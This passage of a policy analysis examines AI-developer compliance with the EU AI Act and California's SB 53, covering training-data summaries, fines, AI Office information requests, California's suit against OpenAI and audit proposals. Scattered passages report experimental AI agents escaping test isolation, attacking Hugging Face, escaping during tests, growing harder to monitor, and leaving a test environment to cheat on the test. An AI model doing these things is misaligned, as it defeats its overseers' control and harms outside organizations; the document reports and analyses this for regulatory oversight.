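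The innocent explanation is that OpenAI learned from a frightening failure and wanted every developer to take the same precautions. This is somewhat more plausible because OpenAI had already suggested writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law in June, before the attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). But the same proposal would then have stopped states from making their own rules. OpenAI may have wanted stronger rules, a single set of rules, or both.

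### Which explanation fits which duty

No single explanation fits every duty. The table gives the best current match for each, with the evidence that could overturn it.

| Duty or decision | Best match | Main reason | Evidence that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data summaries | Commercial interest | Developers know the answers, and small projects with less to lose give more of them | Legal advice showing that companies honestly thought a list of site types was enough |
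| Thresholds for loss of control | Technical capacity for the shared vagueness; interpretation for the differences | No reliable test exists, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own threshold | A company privately using a precise threshold that it left out of its framework |
| Governance sections of frameworks | Commercial interest, though only weakly | Naming a decision-maker is cheap and needs no science | Companies that really hadn't decided who was in charge |
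| Explaining revisions | Unclear for most companies; cost is unlikely for any | A short list of changes takes little work | Drafts showing that staff tried to list everything and missed some |
| Applying a framework to a new model | Commercial interest, helped by technical gaps | In the public disputes, each reading allowed the release | A large number of unreported strict readings |
| Incident reporting | Unclear | Reports are confidential, and few incidents meet the legal definitions | Does not apply until the reports or internal logs are available |

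The entry on governance is weak because a company might leave out a name through indifference rather than for commercial gain. Indifference isn't one of the four explanations, but it could account for many omissions that would cost little to fix and that nobody complains about.

Internal documents would most directly separate these explanations. If a company's lawyers warned that listing the websites it crawled would invite lawsuits, that would support the commercial explanation. If engineers said they couldn't produce the list, that would support technical capacity. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some documents public, though it concerns the Hugging Face attack and may not produce any about the company's frameworks.

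Staffing figures would help researchers judge whether cost or technical capacity explains the differences in compliance. They would need to know how many people at each company test models and handle compliance, and how long those people have before a release. A rich company with few testers has probably chosen not to hire more. Unfilled vacancies at high salaries would instead suggest a shortage of specialists. None of the laws compared here requires companies to publish these figures.

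A researcher could also look for companies that differ in only one important way. NVIDIA is a partial example. It is as rich as any developer, but it earns most of its money from chips, so it has less to lose by describing its training data. Its summaries got better transparency grades than those of its large rivals. A researcher could also compare how one company responds to different rules. xAI, for example, filled in the EU's form while challenging a similar law in California.

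Anthropic's change of policy allows a comparison over time. Karnofsky expects honest risk assessments to be easier now that an unwelcome finding no longer triggers a pause. If he is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. But its models have also become more capable since February 2026, so a rise in the number of crossings would not by itself show that he is right. Testing his prediction would require comparing how staff judged borderline results before and after the change, and only Anthropic has those records.

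## What enforcement has changed

The threat of European fines has probably led more developers to publish a training-data summary, but the summaries are hardly more specific than before. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is far smaller, and the state doesn't seem to have imposed any penalties under it. California has sued OpenAI, but the caption of its complaint cites two older laws.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and no developer is known to have paid a fine under either the AI Act or SB 53. The evidence is therefore mostly about how companies respond to the threat of punishment.

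### What a violation can cost

The Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. The table lists the powers reported in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
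| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None confirmed |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September. It is unclear whether the developers gave the agency access voluntarily.

The largest possible fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of it.

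A company can also be fined without breaking any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, points out that refusing an information request is enough. According to Cornelißen, a false, incomplete or misleading reply is also enough. A vague answer to the AI Office is therefore riskier than a vague answer on a company's website, and fines may narrow the differences in what companies tell the Office before they narrow the differences in what companies publish.

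Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that settled this way would have duties its rivals don't have.

California's attorney general has to ask a court for a penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. On that figure, the largest EU fine would be almost $600 million, or 11 days' revenue, while the maximum for one SB 53 violation would be about 26 minutes' revenue. California would have to prove some 600 violations to match the EU fine, or 60 under the $10 million cap in an earlier version of the bill.

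The comparison is rough, partly because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company is well below its current annualized revenue. But only the European maximum rises as a company grows. California could also seek penalties for several violations at once. The Midas Project alleged at least three in its complaint about GPT-6 Astra and two earlier releases, and the penalties for three would total at most $3 million.

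Losing access to the European market could cost more than any fine. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose as much from 55 days without sales there as from the maximum fine. A recall seems unlikely for a badly completed form, however, so this threat mostly affects compliance with the safety duties.

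### More summaries, but not clearly better ones

Developers have had to publish training-data summaries since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine those that didn't. The summaries are therefore a rough test of how the threat of fines affects compliance. In early 2026 researchers could find only a handful. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and the number had doubled by early December.

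| | 7 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries found | 39 | 80 |
| Models listed as missing a summary | 20 | 46 |
| Summaries as a share of both | 66% | 63% |
| Chinese developers with a summary | 1 | 4 |
| Transparency grades | Mostly C | Median C+ |
| Usefulness grades | C- to D | Median C |

Some companies acted just before the Commission could fine them. Google's overdue summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, and two of xAI's summaries are dated 8 July and 29 July. The duty had applied to Google all along, so the approaching enforcement deadline explains the timing better than the duty does.

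The increase after August is harder to interpret. Developers kept releasing models, and the number of missing summaries grew slightly faster than the number of published ones. If penalties had made companies much more willing to publish, the published share should have risen. But the AI Accountability Lab also said in August that it would start counting related models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately, which adds to the missing list even if no company changes its behavior. One summary can also cover several models, so the published share isn't a true compliance rate.

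Better searching probably also explains part of the growth. The Lab found some companies' pages only by accident, but after that it could easily find each new summary posted there. It also asks readers to send in summaries it has missed.

Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries. The Lab hadn't graded 12 of those 20 by December. In August it had graded all but one of its 39 summaries, so it must have found at least 11 of those 12 later. Most are for old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. So at least a quarter of the increase came from Microsoft, and fear of an immediate fine can't explain most of that, though the company may have wanted to finish early.

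The best evidence that enforcement worked comes from Chinese developers. In August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it also listed four from ByteDance and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent. In between, the Commission sent formal requests to companies that hadn't published a summary, including several Chinese ones. It hasn't said which, so it is plausible but unproven that the requests led to the new summaries. The Lab had also named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi as notable absentees in August, and its December list still had no summaries from them.

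The grades may have risen a little, but they are hard to compare. The August post gives only typical grades. It includes a C-, which no summary in the December table received, so the Lab may have changed its scale. The mix of developers also changed.

Following one developer over time is more informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission gained its powers, and its summary got a C+ and a D+, the same grades as the summary for the older GPT-5.2. All five of Mistral's graded summaries have the same pair of grades. Anthropic got a C for seven models and a C+ for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its more recent models. xAI revised its Grok 4.5 summary ten days after the powers began, but the new version was fuller in some places and vaguer in others.

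Penalties therefore seem to have affected whether companies publish a summary more than how much they say in it. This is what one would expect if companies fear a fine but also have something to lose by disclosing. The Commission can spot a missing summary at once, but it would have to argue about whether a vague one is "sufficiently detailed". A missing list of crawled websites is also easy to spot, because the form is specific about what the list must contain. If the Commission fined one developer for leaving the list out, the others' next summaries would be much better evidence than any available now of whether penalties affect how much companies disclose.

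There is no comparable test for SB 53. Companies had published safety frameworks before it took effect, and Zhu's figures on how openly companies revise these frameworks cover too few cases to show an effect.

### The first information requests

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, though sources give dates as late as 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, gives the earlier date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus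 primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

The requests had two strands. The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These were developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
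- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Office titled the document "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

In August Virkkunen declined to name any company that had received a request, and said the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. In October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Stanciuc also dates the OpenAI and Anthropic requests to October. These requests were probably not part of the first batch, which went mainly to companies that weren't yet talking to the Office.

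According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later sent both companies further questions about how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had announced no findings. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Both companies have signed the whole Code of Practice. No such plan is known for Meta, which refused to sign. Signing was supposed to bring lighter supervision, but a company whose agents break into other organizations attracts attention whether or not it has signed. If the investigations open, they will be a poor guide to which companies comply worst, because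 the Commission chose its targets after visible incidents.

The investigations may also fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. A defeat for the Commission would leave a large gap in the Act's coverage, since companies do some of their riskiest work before release.

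The Office has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 in July, according to Stan. Even if they all worked only on the first round of requests, there would be almost one company per person. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models. Those channels could bring in evidence that staff wouldn't have time to look for, though reading it would also take staff time.

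### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

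The California Attorney General's Office brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint's caption and opening pages don't mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and a breach of SB 53 would be one.

The state's choice of laws is striking because some of its allegations resemble an SB 53 case. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and prohibits false or misleading statements about the relevant risks.

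But a case under SB 53 would have been harder for three reasons. California had already decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting. OpenAI's current framework covers internally used models only "in some cases". And SB 53 exempts misleading statements a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The older laws also let the state seek more remedies. It is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the alleged nuisance, return improperly obtained money, and surrender any profits from the violations. It is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

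That penalty could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the combined total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders are probably more important than a $400,000 penalty, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

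OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the suit publicly by early December. In a 26 August report, it had acknowledged that experimental models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. It said that the incident hadn't affected customer data and that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 didn't. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the incidents by the time of the suit, according to Xinhua, and the subpoena revealed a total about three times that. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, saying it answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

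The state doesn't seem to have subpoenaed OpenAI's rivals about similar incidents. The suit against OpenAI may lead other developers to secure their tests better, but it does much less to show whether they have the same problems.

The case has not tested SB 53 either. In February, Fortune (2026) described the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex as a possible first test of the law that could set a precedent. Ten months later, no case under the law is public, even though xAI's unexplained revision of its framework in June looks like an easier violation to prove. The violation would be the absence of a public document, so proving it wouldn't require judging how dangerous a model is. If California took no action, other companies could reasonably conclude that breaching minor duties under SB 53 carries little risk.

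### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies also have to judge how long the state laws will last. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress doesn't seem to have passed an act overriding SB 53 by early December 2026.

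Congress has become less likely to block state laws without replacing them. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. A federal law with its own safety duties, like the one OpenAI proposed in June, is still possible. It would give every developer in the country the same duties, but it could also keep those duties at SB 53's level, with the same discretion for companies.

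The uncertainty weakens the state laws even while they remain in force. A company that expects Congress to replace SB 53 within two years has less reason to build a large compliance team for it. California's suit may be less vulnerable to a federal law aimed at AI regulation, which might, depending on its wording, leave general laws on unfair competition and nuisance in place.

### Tighter forms

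The AI Office expects to revise its template for training-data summaries over time. A stricter version could require a version number for each Common Crawl dataset, rule out "Other" as an answer to a yes-or-no question, and make developers upload the list of websites before they can submit the form. Changes like these would remove most of the excuses based on interpretation and burden companies very little.

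The best argument against relying on a clearer, more detailed form is that the current one already asks precisely for a list of domains, and none of the large developers complied. Clearer wording doesn't help much if companies understand the question and prefer not to answer. More fields would also burden the small developers that already answer well.

Companies object that more detail would expose trade secrets. In its suit against AB 2013, California's training-data law, xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A district court denied xAI's request, and the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief supporting the law, says transparency is "a prerequisite for accountability, competition, and democratic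 oversight".

xAI's appeal rests on American law, so it can't affect the European template. But if xAI won, California would struggle to adopt a template nearly as detailed. The objection is also much stronger for a list of websites than for a crawler's name.

Forms would work less well for safety frameworks. Officials can require a company to state who approves a release and how it compares a model with the tools people already have. To require a particular threshold for loss of control, they would need to know what the threshold should be. Ball's warning that officials could lock in bad practice is persuasive for thresholds, but it is no reason to let a company omit who approves a release.

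### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a company could check whether its answers are true, which a stricter form can't do. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

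An audit would settle some disputes much better than others. An auditor with access to Google's records could probably determine in a day whether the upgraded Deep Think was running on a new model, because that is a question of fact. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework meant. A private auditor could have given an opinion on that, but it would have had no more authority than the Midas Project to decide the matter, which needs a regulator or a court.

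The usual objections to audits are that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and that a thorough audit costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. An audit also cannot make up for a framework with little substance, as Gallagher argues.

To check a claim about a model's hidden behavior, an auditor may need its weights or raw reasoning, but each additional person with that access increases the risk that the model will leak. In its first requests, the AI Office asked developers how they prevent theft and how much access they give outsiders. Auditors could work on the company's premises and computers, which would reduce the risk but let the company control more of what they see.

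Government inspectors would avoid the conflict of interest, but the AI Office doesn't have enough of them. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely each year. It could choose some at random instead of waiting for the next publicized incident, so that every developer had a reason to prepare.

### A list of judgments to disclose

Martino Lena proposes a public list of value judgments that each developer would have to explain to the AI Office, which would require less access and fewer staff than an audit. The list might include questions that companies have answered differently, such as how to score a refused request, which year's tools to use as the baseline for a biological threshold, and when an update counts as a new model.

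The Office wouldn't need to know the right answer. It would only need to see that one company repeatedly chose the option that made its models look safer, and then ask why. This would also help separate honest differences of interpretation from those driven by commercial interest.

But a company could make the decision for other reasons and then write a polished justification to meet the requirement. Publishing the answers might also lower standards, because a cautious company would see that its rivals weren't cautious and that the Office hadn't objected. If the records stayed confidential, rivals couldn't copy them, but outsiders couldn't check them either.

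The list would also become outdated quickly. A list written in 2024 probably wouldn't have included how to classify an agent that leaves its test environment to cheat on the test. A company could decide it needn't explain any judgment missing from the list. The Office could reduce this problem by asking for any other judgment that could have changed a result, but the company would then decide which judgments qualified.

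SB 53 assigns no California agency to keep such a list or review the answers, so the state would need new legislation. In New York, however, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules from January 2027. It could ask for these records without new legislation, if the courts accept that its powers extend that far.
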